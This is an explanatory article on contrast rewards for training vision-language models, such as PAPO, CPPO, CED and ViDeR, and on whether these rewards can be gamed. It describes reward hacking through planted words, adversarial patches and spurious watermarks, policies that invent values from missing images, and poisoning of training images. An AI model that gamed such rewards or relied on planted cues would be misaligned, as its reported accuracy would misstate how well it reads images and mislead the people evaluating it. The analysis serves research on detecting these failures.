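# Can grounding rewards based on input contrasts be gamed by adversarial inputs?

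## Rewards that compare answers with and without the evidence

A vision-language model takes an image and text and writes text in response. Given a bar chart and the question "Which store sold the fewest units?", it writes an answer, usually after some paragraphs of reasoning. These models are known to often get the answer from the wording of the question or from general knowledge, and hardly use the image. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to correct this by training models with contrast rewards. The training program calculates how probable the model's answer is with the original image and with the image hidden or damaged, and gives a higher reward when the probability drops without the intact image.

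If an answer becomes less likely when the image is removed, something in the image mattered to the answer, but it wasn't necessarily the right thing. The answer might have relied on a misleading printed word, a sticker designed to fool the model, or a hospital's watermark that happens to go with one diagnosis. Removing the image would make the answer less likely in these cases too. Whether such features can earn the reward, and whether a model trained on the reward would come to rely on them, depends on details of the training.

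### Training on checkable answers

A vision-language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the image, the question and the response so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MIRL*, write as

p(y | I, q) = ∏ p(yₜ | I, q, y₍<t₎)

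where I is the image, q the question and yₜ the token at position t. Researchers call the model, seen as a probability distribution over responses, a policy. Training changes the policy so that some responses become more likely and others less.

In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, every training question comes with a known correct answer. The policy generates a response, a simple program extracts the final answer, and the reward is 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. Some set-ups add a small reward for correct formatting. The method takes little effort because nobody has to grade the reasoning. It is now a standard way to improve models at mathematics and science questions.

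The usual algorithm is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for text-based mathematics. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, often five or eight. The algorithm scores each response, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of five responses are right, the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each right response gets +1.22 and each wrong one gets −0.82. The update then makes the tokens in responses with positive scores more likely and those in responses with negative scores less likely, with a limit on the size of each step. If all five responses are right, or all five are wrong, every standardised score is zero and the correctness reward contributes nothing to the update. A group of five contains both right and wrong responses 94% of the time when the policy gets the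 question right half the time, but only 23% of the time when it gets the question right 95% of the time.

### What a correct answer leaves open

A single reward for a whole response gives little information. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a reward of zero does not distinguish a misread diagram from an algebra mistake. Misreading seems to be the more common problem. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, manually reviewed 200 wrong answers from a small model trained with GRPO and attributed 67% of them to errors in perceiving the image.

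A reward of 1 is also ambiguous, which matters more here. If the question can be answered from its text alone, a response that ignores the image gets the same reward as one based on a correct reading of it.

Many training questions are like this. In *DISCOVER*, Gholami, Chandhok and colleagues (2026) audited 2,000 random prompts from ViRL39K, a collection of about 39,000 image questions that much of the research on contrast rewards uses for training. They had a small model with two billion parameters, Qwen3-VL-2B, answer each prompt eight times from the text alone, and compared its success rate with its rate when it had the image. The model solved 24.2% of the prompts from text alone, and the image clearly helped on only 31.8%. The remaining 44% include prompts that the model could not solve either way, so these figures don't show that two thirds of the collection does not need its images.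 The shares also depend on the model and on the thresholds for "solved" and "clearly helped". A stronger model would probably solve more of the prompts from text.

In the same audit, Gholami and colleagues also found almost no correlation (−0.02) between a prompt's text-only score and the variance of its scores with the image. GRPO learns from prompts where the group's scores vary, and this result suggests that those prompts are not obviously more likely to be ones where the image matters.

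In *Thinking with Deltas*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on ViRL39K with correctness rewards, once with GRPO and once with its variant DAPO. They then tested both trained models on six benchmarks of mathematics and science questions with the real image, with a plain black or white image in its place, and with no image.

| Average accuracy (%) | Real image | Black or white image | Text only |
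|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.0 | not reported | not reported |
| After GRPO | 62.0 | 59.8 | 58.3 |
| After DAPO | 55.8 | 55.4 | 56.3 |

The GRPO policy kept about 94% of its accuracy without any image, and the DAPO policy did very slightly better without one. On MathVista, one of the six benchmarks, blank images raised the DAPO policy's accuracy from 61.9% to 65.4%. Both policies scored higher without images than the untrained model did with them. In some of the published transcripts, the policy invents values that it would have needed to read from the missing figure and still gives the right answer.

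Gao and colleagues conclude that the policies have become "blind reasoners". I would be more careful, because without a blind score for the untrained model, we can't tell how much of the blindness came from training. Guessing also inflates the figures.

 

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, show how large that effect can be. They subtract the accuracy that random guessing would give before comparing blind and sighted scores:

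corrected retention = (blind accuracy − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance)

On the plain ratio, an untrained three-billion-parameter model seems to keep 83% of its accuracy on the benchmark BLINK without images, and 85% on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse. After the correction, the figures are 27% and 66%. The same caution applies to *MIRAGE* (2026), where four leading commercial models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without images, averaged over six benchmarks. It applies even more to *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), where, for 2,190 of 4,751 image questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. Five independent guesses at a four-option question would include a correct one about three times in four.

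Some questions are hard to guess without the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models answered 40–69% of one set of questions correctly with the image and only 5–9% without it. How much a model appears to ignore images therefore depends partly on the questions, and a benchmark full of guessable ones will make any model appear to ignore them.

Ye and colleagues also tested more directly what the reward teaches by removing the images during training. They ran GRPO on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems, with every training image replaced by a gray canvas. When tested with real images, the three-billion-parameter model had improved 52% as much as it did when trained on real images, and a seven-billion-parameter model had improved 78% as much, which suggests that much of the apparent visual learning did not require seeing the training images.

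Their results are not fully consistent with the table above, however. Their smaller model, trained on real images, fell from about 41% to 11% on Geometry3K when they removed the test images. The GRPO policy in *Thinking with Deltas* fell only from 40.2% to 37.8% on the same benchmark with blank images. The two experiments used different model sizes and training data, and it is unclear which difference matters. Both support a narrower conclusion, that a rising score under a correctness reward is poor evidence that the policy has learned to use images.

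Rewarding correct answers can teach a policy to use the image when it can't answer without it. Ye and colleagues built plots of labelled points with questions such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?", which are nearly impossible to answer without seeing the plot. Thirty training steps on the real plots raised accuracy on new, denser plots by 32 percentage points, while training on gray canvases produced almost no gain. When the prompt included a caption from which the policy could read the answer, the gain fell to 12 points. This shows a policy earning the same reward in an easier way, though it doesn't test words planted in images, because the caption was outside the image.

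### The basic contrast

Building questions that require the image is laborious, and most existing training data does not qualify. Contrast rewards leave the data alone and change the training signal. The simplest form is

s = log p(answer | image, question) − log p(answer | altered image, question)

with natural logarithms. The alteration, or evidence removal, may mask part of the image, black it out or replace it. The policy writes its response only once, with the original image. The training program then feeds the same response back in alongside the altered image and reads off the probability of each token. Nothing needs a second answer or a human label, only a second pass through the model.

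Suppose the policy answers "40" to a question about a chart, with probability 0.90. If the probability falls to 0.30 when the program masks the chart, s = log(0.90/0.30) = 1.10. If it falls only to 0.85, s = 0.06. In the second case the policy is almost as likely to give the same answer without the chart, so the contrast adds almost nothing to the reward. On the quarter of ViRL39K that can be solved from the text alone, a correct answer is therefore meant to earn the point for correctness but almost no bonus for using the image.

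Because s depends on a ratio, a fall in probability from 0.003 to 0.001 also gives 1.10, although the policy would almost never write that answer. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so a confident mistake that depends on the image scores as well as an equally confident correct answer. This is why designers combine the contrast with a correctness reward. For longer responses, s is a sum over tokens, so small differences add up. If every token becomes 5% less likely, s reaches 5.1 for a response of 100 tokens.

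Published methods vary this basic form. Wang and colleagues build a training term from the same probability ratio, while *VIG* (Luo, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy's uncertainty about each next token with and without the image. All these methods measure sensitivity, meaning how much the policy's probabilities change when the input changes. But their designers want grounding, where the response depends on the evidence that justifies it.

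### Distorting the reward and learning to exploit it

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing better at the task it stands for. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the reward rises while performance on the real objective gets worse. Under the looser definition, a policy would be hacking a contrast reward if its s kept rising while it read charts no better than before.

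Three kinds of image feature could plausibly produce a high s for a bad reason. A typographic attack is text placed in an image that makes a model respond to the words instead of the objects shown, such as a note reading "orange" stuck to an apple. An adversarial patch is a small region of an image that an attacker has optimised to dominate the model's output, whatever else is in the picture. A spurious feature, which can occur without an attacker, correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not justify it, such as a hospital watermark that appears mostly on scans of sick patients.

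In the apple example, if the policy answers "orange" because of the note, blacking out the whole image also removes the note, so the probability of "orange" falls and s is high. The correctness reward would catch this case because the answer is wrong, but it would not catch reliance on a note reading "apple", or on the watermark on a scan that really does show disease.

One question is whether an outsider who can slip images into the training data can distort the reward by adding words or patches that make s high for responses that rely on them. Researchers can check this without training anything, by computing s on doctored images. A separate question is whether the policy can learn to exploit such features itself. The policy controls only what it writes, so it would have to find features already in its training images and come to depend on them because doing so raises its reward. Showing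 that this happens requires a training run and a comparison with a policy trained without the contrast.

A planted word that raises the score s does not necessarily affect training, partly because GRPO standardises scores within each group of responses. If the word raises s by the same amount for every response in a group, subtracting the group's average cancels the increase. The word affects training only if some responses gain more from it than others, for instance those that repeat it. This protection holds only when the contrast is part of the reward. Some methods instead add it to the training objective as a separate term, which is not standardised.

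## How the main contrast rewards are computed

A designer using the score s must decide which part of the image to hide, which words of the response to score, whether to limit the score, and whether a wrong answer can earn it. Four published methods, PAPO, CPPO, CED and ViDeR, differ in these choices. Each choice changes the conditions under which a misleading word or a spurious feature would earn the reward.

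### PAPO: random masking and a divergence

Wang and colleagues introduced Perception-Aware Policy Optimization (PAPO) in 2025, and later papers often use it as a baseline. PAPO starts from GRPO with five responses to each question. The training program cuts the image into small squares called patches, masks a random 60% of them and recalculates the probabilities of each response. It then adds a term to the training objective that grows as these probabilities move further from those calculated with the full image.

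That term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P(o) · log( P(o) / M(o) )

Here P(o) is the probability of response o with the original image, M(o) is its probability with the masked image, and the sum is over all possible responses. The logarithm inside the sum is the score s, so the divergence is the average s over the responses the policy would write with the original image. It is zero when masking doesn't change the probabilities, and it has no upper limit.

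The full objective, which training tries to maximise, is

GRPO objective + γ · KL(P ‖ M) − η₁ · H(P) − η₂ · H(M)

where γ, the weight of the divergence, is 0.01 or 0.02 in the main runs. H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy's predictions are. Wang and colleagues use the two entropy terms in settings where training would otherwise collapse.

PAPO cannot sum over every possible response, so it estimates the divergence from the responses it has sampled. The published estimate is r − log r − 1, where r = P(o)/M(o). Wang and colleagues take this formula from a 2020 note by John Schulman.

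The ratio in this formula appears to be upside down. The estimate averages out to KL(P ‖ M) only if r is the masked probability divided by the original one. In that case r has an average of exactly 1 over responses drawn from P, which cancels the −1 and leaves the average log-ratio. With the ratio as printed, nothing cancels, and for large ratios the term grows with r itself instead of its logarithm. If a response is three times as likely with the original image, the printed formula gives 3 − 1.10 − 1 = 0.90, while the inverted one gives 0.33 + 1.10 − 1 = 0.43. The gap widens quickly:

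| P(o)/M(o) | Term as printed | Term with the ratio inverted |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 6.70 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 94.4 | 3.62 |

The top row shows a side effect of both versions. The estimate is never negative, so the reward is also positive when masking makes a response more likely.

The two versions differ even more in how strongly they push the policy. As printed, the term pushes up a token's log-probability with strength γ(r − 1). With the ratio inverted, the strength is γ(1 − 1/r), which can't exceed γ. If γ = 0.02 and masking lowers a token's probability from 0.62 to 0.01, then r = 62. The printed version then has a strength of 1.22, the same as the standardised score of a right response in the earlier example with two right answers out of five. The inverted version has a strength of 0.02. A word the policy copies from the image could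 plausibly have a ratio this large, so under the printed formula a single copied word could count as much as getting the answer right.

The printed term may be a misprint. The same equation omits the minus sign from the entropy formula, so taken literally it would raise the entropies that Wang and colleagues want to keep low. It also uses the ratio for the whole response, although they describe the loss as applying to all tokens. If 100 tokens each became 5% less likely, the whole-response ratio would be 169 and the printed term about 163, which seems too large for stable training. Only the training code would show which version produced the published results.

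In either version, the divergence term is separate from the standardised reward and applies to every response, right or wrong. If the policy confidently misreads a bar as 40, GRPO pushes the probability of that response down because it is wrong, while the divergence term pushes it up because the response depends on the image. Wang and colleagues report average relative gains of 4.4% to 17.5% over training without the term, but the 17.5% figure comes from a comparison with a baseline whose training had collapsed.

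### CPPO: selected tokens, two altered images and a gate

In *CPPO*, Rezaei, Gholami and colleagues (2026) object that PAPO's divergence has no limit, covers tokens unrelated to the image, and reinforces misreadings in wrong responses. Their method, Contrastive Perception Policy Optimization, changes all three features.

To find the tokens that matter, the program makes a content-removing version of the image, either by masking a random 80% of the patches or by keeping only a random crop covering 30% of the image. For each token in the response, it then compares the entropy of the policy's prediction with and without the content:

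ΔH = H(token | content-removing image) − H(token | original image)

Suppose that with the original image the policy gives "40" a probability of 0.9 and one alternative 0.1, for an entropy of 0.33. If it spreads its probability evenly over five numbers when the chart is removed, the entropy rises to 1.61 and ΔH is 1.28. A connecting word such as "therefore" would be almost as predictable without the chart, so its ΔH would be small. The program keeps the half of the tokens with the largest ΔH.

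The choice of half comes from small runs on Geometry3K, where scoring half of the tokens gave an average accuracy of 38.6%, against 36.2% for scoring all of them and 34.7% for plain GRPO. But the selection does not separate good evidence from bad, because the model becomes less certain of both a number read off a chart and a word copied off a sticker when the mask hides them.

For the selected tokens, the program also makes a content-preserving version of the image, with mild changes such as altered colours, blur or a slight rotation. It calculates two divergences per token: K⁺, between the predictions on the original and content-preserving images, and K⁻, between the predictions on the original and content-removing images. The loss, a form known as InfoNCE, is

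L = log( 1 + exp( (K⁺ − K⁻) / τ ) )

where τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts. The loss is small when the prediction survives the mild changes but not the removal. With τ = 1 and K⁺ = 0.1, it is 0.69 when K⁻ is also 0.1, 0.31 when K⁻ is 1.1, and 0.05 when K⁻ is 3.1. Because the loss can't fall below zero, the policy gains less and less from widening the gap further. PAPO's divergence keeps paying.

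Rezaei and colleagues checked that both kinds of alteration work as intended. On four benchmarks, the mild changes lowered an untrained model's average accuracy from 42.1% to about 41%, and the removals lowered it to about 27%. The mild changes would presumably also leave a planted word readable, so a response that copied it could still score well.

The last part of the design is a correctness gate, which applies the loss only to responses with a positive standardised score, meaning they scored above their group's average. With a pure correctness reward, these are the right answers in groups that also contain a wrong one. If every response in the group is right, the loss is not applied. If the reward also includes formatting, a wrong but well-formatted response in a group of wrong ones could pass the gate.

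Averaged over seven benchmarks, the three-billion-parameter model reached 40.0% with CPPO and 37.7% with GRPO, and the seven-billion-parameter model reached 48.2% with CPPO and 46.7% with GRPO. CPPO's extra passes through the model add 39% to the smaller model's training time, but the additional computation does not seem to explain its gain. On four of the benchmarks, GRPO reached 39.5% with twice as many passes over the training data, while CPPO reached 40.5%.

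### CED: an evidence region against control regions

PAPO and CPPO hide most of the image at random, so their rewards don't show which part mattered. *Evidence-RL* (2026) introduces counterfactual evidence disentanglement (CED), which hides one region at a time and tests whether the region that ought to matter has more influence than the others.

The program takes its evidence region from COCO, a collection of photographs in which people have drawn boxes around objects. It also picks three control regions of the same area that barely overlap the box. The model's image encoder turns the picture into a grid of vectors, and the program removes a region by overwriting the vectors that cover it with the average of their neighbours. For each region, it then calculates how much support the answer loses, which is the score s with only that region removed.

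The evidence margin m compares the evidence region with the controls:

m = tanh( [s(evidence) − mean of s(controls)] / [standard deviation of s(controls) + ε] )

The function tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A response that is equally sensitive to any kind of damage has an m near zero. A correct answer based on a watermark also has an m near zero if the watermark is in a corner that neither the box nor the controls cover. This protection, which PAPO and CPPO lack, disappears if the watermark lies inside the box.

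The reward combines the margin with a correctness score C:

reward = C · g(m) + 0.10 · m, where g(m) = ½ · (1 + tanh(m / 0.20))

The gate g(m) sets the fraction of the correctness score that the response keeps. It is 0.50 at m = 0, so a response with a correct answer that depends no more on the evidence region than on the controls still keeps half the score. The gate rises to 0.88 at m = 0.2 and 0.99 at m = 0.5.

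Suppose, for example, that when the program removes a control region, the answer's log-probability falls by 0.40 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.20.

| Support lost without the evidence region | Share of the answer's probability that remains | m | g(m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 67% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.44 | 64% | 0.2 | 0.88 |
| 0.51 | 60% | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 1.10 | 33% | 1.0 | 1.00 |

An answer therefore earns almost the full gate if it keeps 60% of its probability without the evidence region and 67% without a typical control region. If it kept only 33% without the evidence region, the gate would rise by less than 0.01. Because the gate is nearly saturated once a region has slightly more influence than its controls, a word planted inside the box could earn nearly all of the reward without dominating the answer.

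The margin is also noisy. With only three controls, the standard deviation is a rough estimate and can be very small by chance. If it were 0.01 in the example above, a loss of 0.406 instead of 0.40 would be enough to reach 99% of the gate. In a check on seven types of question, removing the COCO region reduced support more than removing random regions did in 64% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The average margin was 0.268, which corresponds to a gate of 0.94. A randomly chosen object box gave an average margin of 0.015, so the signal does depend on which region is chosen.

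The term 0.10 · m adds a small incentive beyond the gate, a difference of about 0.05 between the last two rows of the table. The published settings cap the reward at 1.00, which would remove this incentive for answers with a correctness score near 1. However, one published example has a reward of 1.04, so it is unclear how the cap works in practice.

The same term lets a wrong answer earn up to 0.10 for depending on the evidence region, because the reward is 0.10 · m when C is zero. C combines two scores that the program derives from log-probabilities, one for the answer with a weight of 0.30 and one for the whole response with a weight of 0.70, so it is not simply a right-or-wrong score.

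An example in *Evidence-RL* shows the intended effect. Two responses correctly answer "4" to a question about a car's wheels. The first assumes that the car has two wheels at the front and two at the back, while the second describes the actual arrangement of one front wheel, two rear wheels and a spare. The first response gets a gate of 0.18 and a reward of 0.11, and the second gets a gate of 1.00 and a reward of 0.78.

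By default, CED scores only the final answer, because scoring the entire reasoning led the policy to shorten it. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the full method raised average accuracy on nine benchmarks from 61.19% to 67.13%.

### ViDeR: hiding what the response looked at

CED needs training images on which someone has drawn boxes, and all three methods described so far use known correct answers. The Visual-Dependence Reward (ViDeR), introduced in *Same Answer, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), needs neither. It adapts a model to a new task using 20 test questions without answers.

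For each question, the policy generates 32 responses. The program uses agreement instead of correctness, measured as p(a), the share of the 32 responses that give answer a. It then scores 16 of the responses on how much they depend on the image, in four steps.

1. It reads off the model's attention weights, which describe how strongly each word of the reasoning draws on each part of the image, and adds them up over the whole reasoning.
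2. It blacks out the 60% of the image that received the most attention. Each response therefore gets its own altered image.
3. It feeds the response back in with the altered image and calculates d, the fall in each token's log-probability. If the token becomes more likely, d is set to zero.
4. It turns each d into a token score and averages the scores into a response score S, giving more weight to tokens that drew heavily on the hidden parts.

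The token score and the final reward are

token score = α · d / (1 + d)

reward = p(a) · (1 + S)

where α is the token's probability with the original image divided by the probability of the policy's favourite token at that point. The fraction d/(1 + d) always stays below 1, so S does too, and the bonus can at most double the reward.

The basic score s is the same whether a token's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30 or from 0.003 to 0.001. In both cases d is 1.10 and the fraction is 0.52. The factor α corrects this by lowering the scores of unlikely tokens. If "40" is the policy's most likely token, with a probability of 0.90, α is 1 and the token scores 0.52. For an alternative with a probability of 0.003, α is 0.0033 and the score is about 0.002.

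Wrong answers can earn the full reward if they are popular. If 20 of the 32 responses make the same misreading, p(a) is 0.63 for the wrong answer, and each of those responses that depends on the image also gets a bonus. A minority answer with a higher S can earn more than the majority answer, but only if the majority has less than twice as many votes, because the bonus can at most double the reward.

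The choice of region matters most for adversarial inputs. If a response bases its answer on a planted word, its attention will probably be on that word, so the program will black it out and S will rise. CED at least compares the answer with a region that someone chose independently of the policy, whereas ViDeR measures dependence on whatever the response used. Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem by noting that S does not show whether the policy perceived the evidence correctly.

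The score seems to carry useful information on ordinary images. In a test with the one-billion-parameter model InternVL3-1B, a reward based on S alone raised average accuracy from 47.9% to 60.9%. Agreement alone raised it to 59.0%, and the combination raised it to 62.6%. For each of six models, ViDeR had the highest average across eight benchmarks of any method tested, beating the unadapted model by 0.7 to 14.8 percentage points.

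### Three related designs

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CFPO*, maximise a divergence as PAPO does, but choose more carefully what to remove. They select the links from the question's words to the image whose attention is more than two standard deviations above the average, and replace the information passing through them with an average over the whole image. They report gains of 3.17% to 6.25% over standard reinforcement learning and 1.32% to 2.13% over PAPO.

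Another approach uses the contrast only to distribute credit within a response. In *Not All Tokens See Equally*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce PGPO, which calculates how far the policy's predictions with and without the image diverge at each token, then rescales these divergences from 0 to 1 within the response. Tokens that depend on the image get a larger share of the response's standardised score, but the total stays the same. In a wrong response the total is negative, so most of the penalty falls on the tokens that depend most on the image. The main reported result is an average improvement of 18.7% on seven benchmarks.

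*Staying VIGILant* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIGIL, which trains on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses instead of using GRPO. It adds a loss that is low when the preferred response is much more likely with the image than without it. VIGIL hides the image by blocking all attention from the text to the image. A gate of 1 − tanh(|s|) weakens the loss for responses that already depend on the image. The gate is 0.94 when s is 0.06 and 0.20 when s is 1.10. Xiao and colleagues report that VIGIL matches the best competing methods with 25% as much preference data.

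| Method | What the program removes | Who or what chooses the region | Is the score bounded? | Can wrong answers earn it? | Place in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPO | 60% of patches | Chance | No | Yes | Added term, outside the standardised reward |
| CPPO | 80% of patches, or all but a 30% crop | Chance | Yes, gains level off | Only if they beat their group's average | Added term, outside |
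| CED | One object region, compared with three controls | Boxes drawn by people | Yes | Yes, up to 0.10 | Inside the standardised reward |
| ViDeR | 60% of the image | The response's own attention | Yes, at most doubles the reward | Yes, if other responses agree | Inside |
| CFPO | Information in the strongest question-to-image links | The model's attention | No | Probably, as in PAPO | Added term, outside |
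| PGPO | The whole image | No choice needed | Yes, total credit is fixed | No, it only redistributes the penalty | Reweights the standardised score |
| VIGIL | All access from text to image | No choice needed | Yes, gains level off | Only if the data mark them as preferred | Added to a preference loss, no groups |

### Why the place in training matters

When the contrast is an added term, as in PAPO and CPPO, training adjusts the model directly to increase it. Both sets of probabilities come from the model being trained, so the contrast can grow because a response becomes more likely with the full image or less likely with the damaged one. The second change doesn't require the model to read images any better. In principle, the model could learn to make less confident predictions whenever it sees masked patches.

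In CED and ViDeR, the contrast is a fixed number attached to a finished response. Training can only make the policy more likely to write the responses that scored well, and only differences within a group matter. This looks safer, especially when the contrast is small next to the reward for correctness. *Evidence-RL* relies on this argument. A wrong answer there can earn at most 0.10, so correctness should remain the main influence on training.

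The argument fails when all the responses in a group are wrong. Suppose CED scores five wrong responses, each with a correctness score of zero, and one has a margin of 0.9 while the others have 0.1. The first gets a reward of 0.09 and the others get 0.01 each. The mean is 0.026 and the standard deviation is 0.032, so after standardisation the first response gets +2.0 and the others −0.5. Because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of 0.10, this wrong answer gets a stronger push than the right answer in the earlier example, which got +1.22.

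When every response in a group is right, the contrast alone likewise determines which ones training reinforces. This happens in ViDeR whenever all 32 responses agree. Such groups can be very common. In one diagnostic in *Evidence-RL*, a pure correctness reward gave every response the same score in 95% of groups, and adding CED cut this to 3.5%. The contrast was therefore the only source of score differences in most groups, which is why it helps training and why a flaw in it could matter a great deal.

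CPPO applies its term only to responses that score above their group's average, so the term is zero when every response in a group scores the same. PAPO adds its term to every response. If a watermark reveals the answer to an easy question and every response relies on it equally, the watermark would raise PAPO's term but leave CPPO's at zero. In CED and ViDeR, its effect would cancel out.

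## Why sensitivity to an image is not the same as grounding

A watermark can raise PAPO's term because the term measures whether a response depends on the image, which includes the watermark. CED narrows the test to one region, but that region can also contain more than one thing. Whether this matters depends on the difference between sensitivity, grounding and robustness.

### Definitions

Sensitivity is always relative to an alteration. If A is an alteration, such as blacking out the left half of the image, the sensitivity of a response y to A is

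s(A) = log p(y | I, q) − log p(y | A(I), q)

This is the basic contrast score with the alteration made explicit. The same response can be very sensitive to one alteration and not at all sensitive to another.

A response is grounded if the policy gives it because of the fact in the image that settles the answer. For "How many units did Store B sell?", that fact is the height of Store B's bar. To test for grounding, a researcher would change only that fact. If the bar goes from 40 to 55, the policy's answer should too.

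A response is robust to a change in the image if the change doesn't affect the fact that determines the answer and the policy still gives the same answer. Recolouring the bars or slightly blurring the image should not change the answer.

Evidence removal does not directly test grounding or robustness. Once the program blacks out Store B's bar, the question no longer has a right answer, so the program can only check that the old answer has become less likely, not that the policy would have found a new one.

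The three properties can come apart. Suppose that several policies all answer "40", correctly, but arrive at it in different ways:

| How the policy arrives at "40" | Sensitive to hiding the image? | Grounded? | Robust to recolouring the bars? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the bar's height | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reads the bar's height, but only if the bars are blue | Yes | Yes | No |
| Says 40 whenever it sees a certain company's logo | Yes | No | Yes |
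| Says 40 whenever the bars are blue | Yes | No | No |
| Says 40 whatever the image shows | No | No | Yes |
| Reads the bar's height, and guesses 40 if it can't see the bar | No | Yes | Yes |

The policy in the bottom row is probably common, because the right answer to a question is often also the best guess without the image. A policy that counts a car's wheels, and would say "three" for a three-wheeled car, may be almost as confident of "four" for an ordinary car when the image is hidden. Its s is close to zero, as it is for a policy that ignores the image.

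Some answers need no support from the image. *Evidence-RL* describes a science question that asks for the mass of a cement truck. The image is a blank placeholder, and the options are 20 tons, 20 pounds and 20 ounces. The model picks the right option from general knowledge before training with CED, but afterwards it replies that it cannot determine the answer from the image, and the benchmark marks it wrong. *Evidence-RL* presents this as the intended behaviour, but general knowledge was a good justification, and depending more on the image would not have improved the answer.

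*Evidence-RL* also uses a narrower definition of grounding, in which an answer is grounded when its support depends on a specific region of the image that holds the evidence. This is easier to measure because a program can remove a region, but the test doesn't show which of the things in that region the policy used.

### Four hard cases

Many charts print the number above the bar, so both show the same figure. Suppose a policy gives "40" a probability of 0.90 with the full chart, 0.88 if either the bar or the number is hidden, and 0.30 if both are. Then s is 0.02 for hiding either one and 1.10 for hiding both. The answer is grounded in the sales figure, but a reward computed by hiding one small region at a time would score it as ungrounded. Larger masks help only partly, because if the bar and the number each fit in one patch, a random 60% mask hides both only about 36% of the time.

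A background that predicts the answer causes the opposite problem, because the response is sensitive to something that doesn't justify it. *SAGE* (2025) gives an example with CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions and whose image encoder many vision-language models reuse. If most photographs of landbirds show land in the background, and their captions mention only the bird, CLIP can come to associate the word "landbird" with the land. It may then mislabel a waterbird standing on land.

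Backgrounds can be evidence of whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird, and a birdwatcher with a blurred photograph would reasonably guess from the surroundings. But a duck in a forest is still a waterbird, so the background does not determine the answer, and a policy should not need it when the bird is clearly visible.

A true caption inside the image is harder to classify. A sales figure printed on a chart is proper evidence, because the chart's maker presumably took it from the data. A sticker reading "apple" on an apple is a different kind of evidence when the question is what the object is. In both cases, a model can answer correctly by reading the text, and hiding the text can change its answer. The difference shows only when someone changes the object and leaves the sticker in place.

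Finally, an answer can change just because the mask looks strange. A policy might identify a bird correctly, then assign that answer a lower probability when a black rectangle covers an empty patch of sky. Its answer is sensitive to the alteration even though the rectangle hides nothing that helps identify the bird.

### Two policies that earn the same reward

These cases suggest a more general problem, which *Evidence-RL* states formally for rewards that depend only on text. A judge that sees only the question and the answer must give the same score to two responses that both say "4", even if one comes from counting wheels and the other from a guess. In its proof, *Evidence-RL* compares two predictors that produce the same joint distribution of images, questions, answers and rewards, but differ in grounding. Any training objective that is an average of some function of those four quantities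 has the same value for both predictors, because the average depends only on the joint distribution.

*Evidence-RL* argues that CED escapes this limit because the program needs the image to calculate the evidence margin. The formal version of this argument assumes that the margin carries some information about grounding beyond what the image, question, answer and reward provide. It then concludes that knowing the margin reduces uncertainty about grounding, which only restates the assumption. The assumption may well be true for many questions, but even then a lot of uncertainty could remain.

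The argument about text-only rewards extends to contrasts. Suppose training uses the alterations A₁ to Aₖ, and calculates the reward for a response y from the known answer and the probabilities

p(y | I, q), p(y | A₁(I), q), …, p(y | Aₖ(I), q)

Suppose two policies assign the same probability to every response, for every training question, on the original image and on each altered one, but one policy uses the object and the other uses a spurious feature. They write each response equally often, and a response earns the same reward whichever policy writes it, so their average rewards are equal. The divergences and entropies in PAPO and CPPO are also equal for the two policies, because they are calculated from these probabilities.

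The condition is a little stricter for some methods. CED overwrites vectors inside the model instead of pixels, so the two policies must also agree after that change. ViDeR and CFPO use the model's attention to decide what to hide, so policies with equal probabilities but different attention could earn different rewards.

Consider a medical scan where the diseased tissue and a hospital's watermark both lie inside the evidence region. In the training data, the watermark appears only on scans of sick patients. One policy uses the tissue and another uses the watermark, and they might give "disease" these probabilities:

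| Image | Right answer | Policy using the tissue | Policy using the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Disease | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Evidence region removed | Unclear | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A control region removed | Disease | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Only the watermark erased | Disease | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Tissue made healthy, watermark kept | Healthy | 0.30 | 0.90 |

CED uses only the top three rows, where the two policies have identical values. Both lose 1.10 of support without the evidence region and 0.02 without a control region, and both earn nearly the full reward. The policies differ in the bottom two rows because each of those rows changes one feature and keeps the other.

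The published checks on CED only change which region the program removes. They don't vary what is inside the region.

Random masking, as in PAPO, will sometimes hide the watermark and leave the tissue visible, so the two policies no longer agree on every altered image. The score can then favour the wrong policy. Suppose the watermark fits in one patch, while the diseased tissue covers four and any one of them is enough to recognise it. A 60% mask hides the watermark 60% of the time, but hides all four tissue patches only 13% of the time. If s is 1.10 when the cue is hidden, as before, and 0 otherwise, the policy using the watermark averages 0.66 and the one using the tissue averages 0.14. If the tissue policy instead needs to see all four patches, a mask hides at least one of them 97% of the time, and its average rises to 1.07, above that of the watermark policy. In both cases the score depends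 on how the evidence is spread over the image, which has little to do with whether the evidence justifies the answer.

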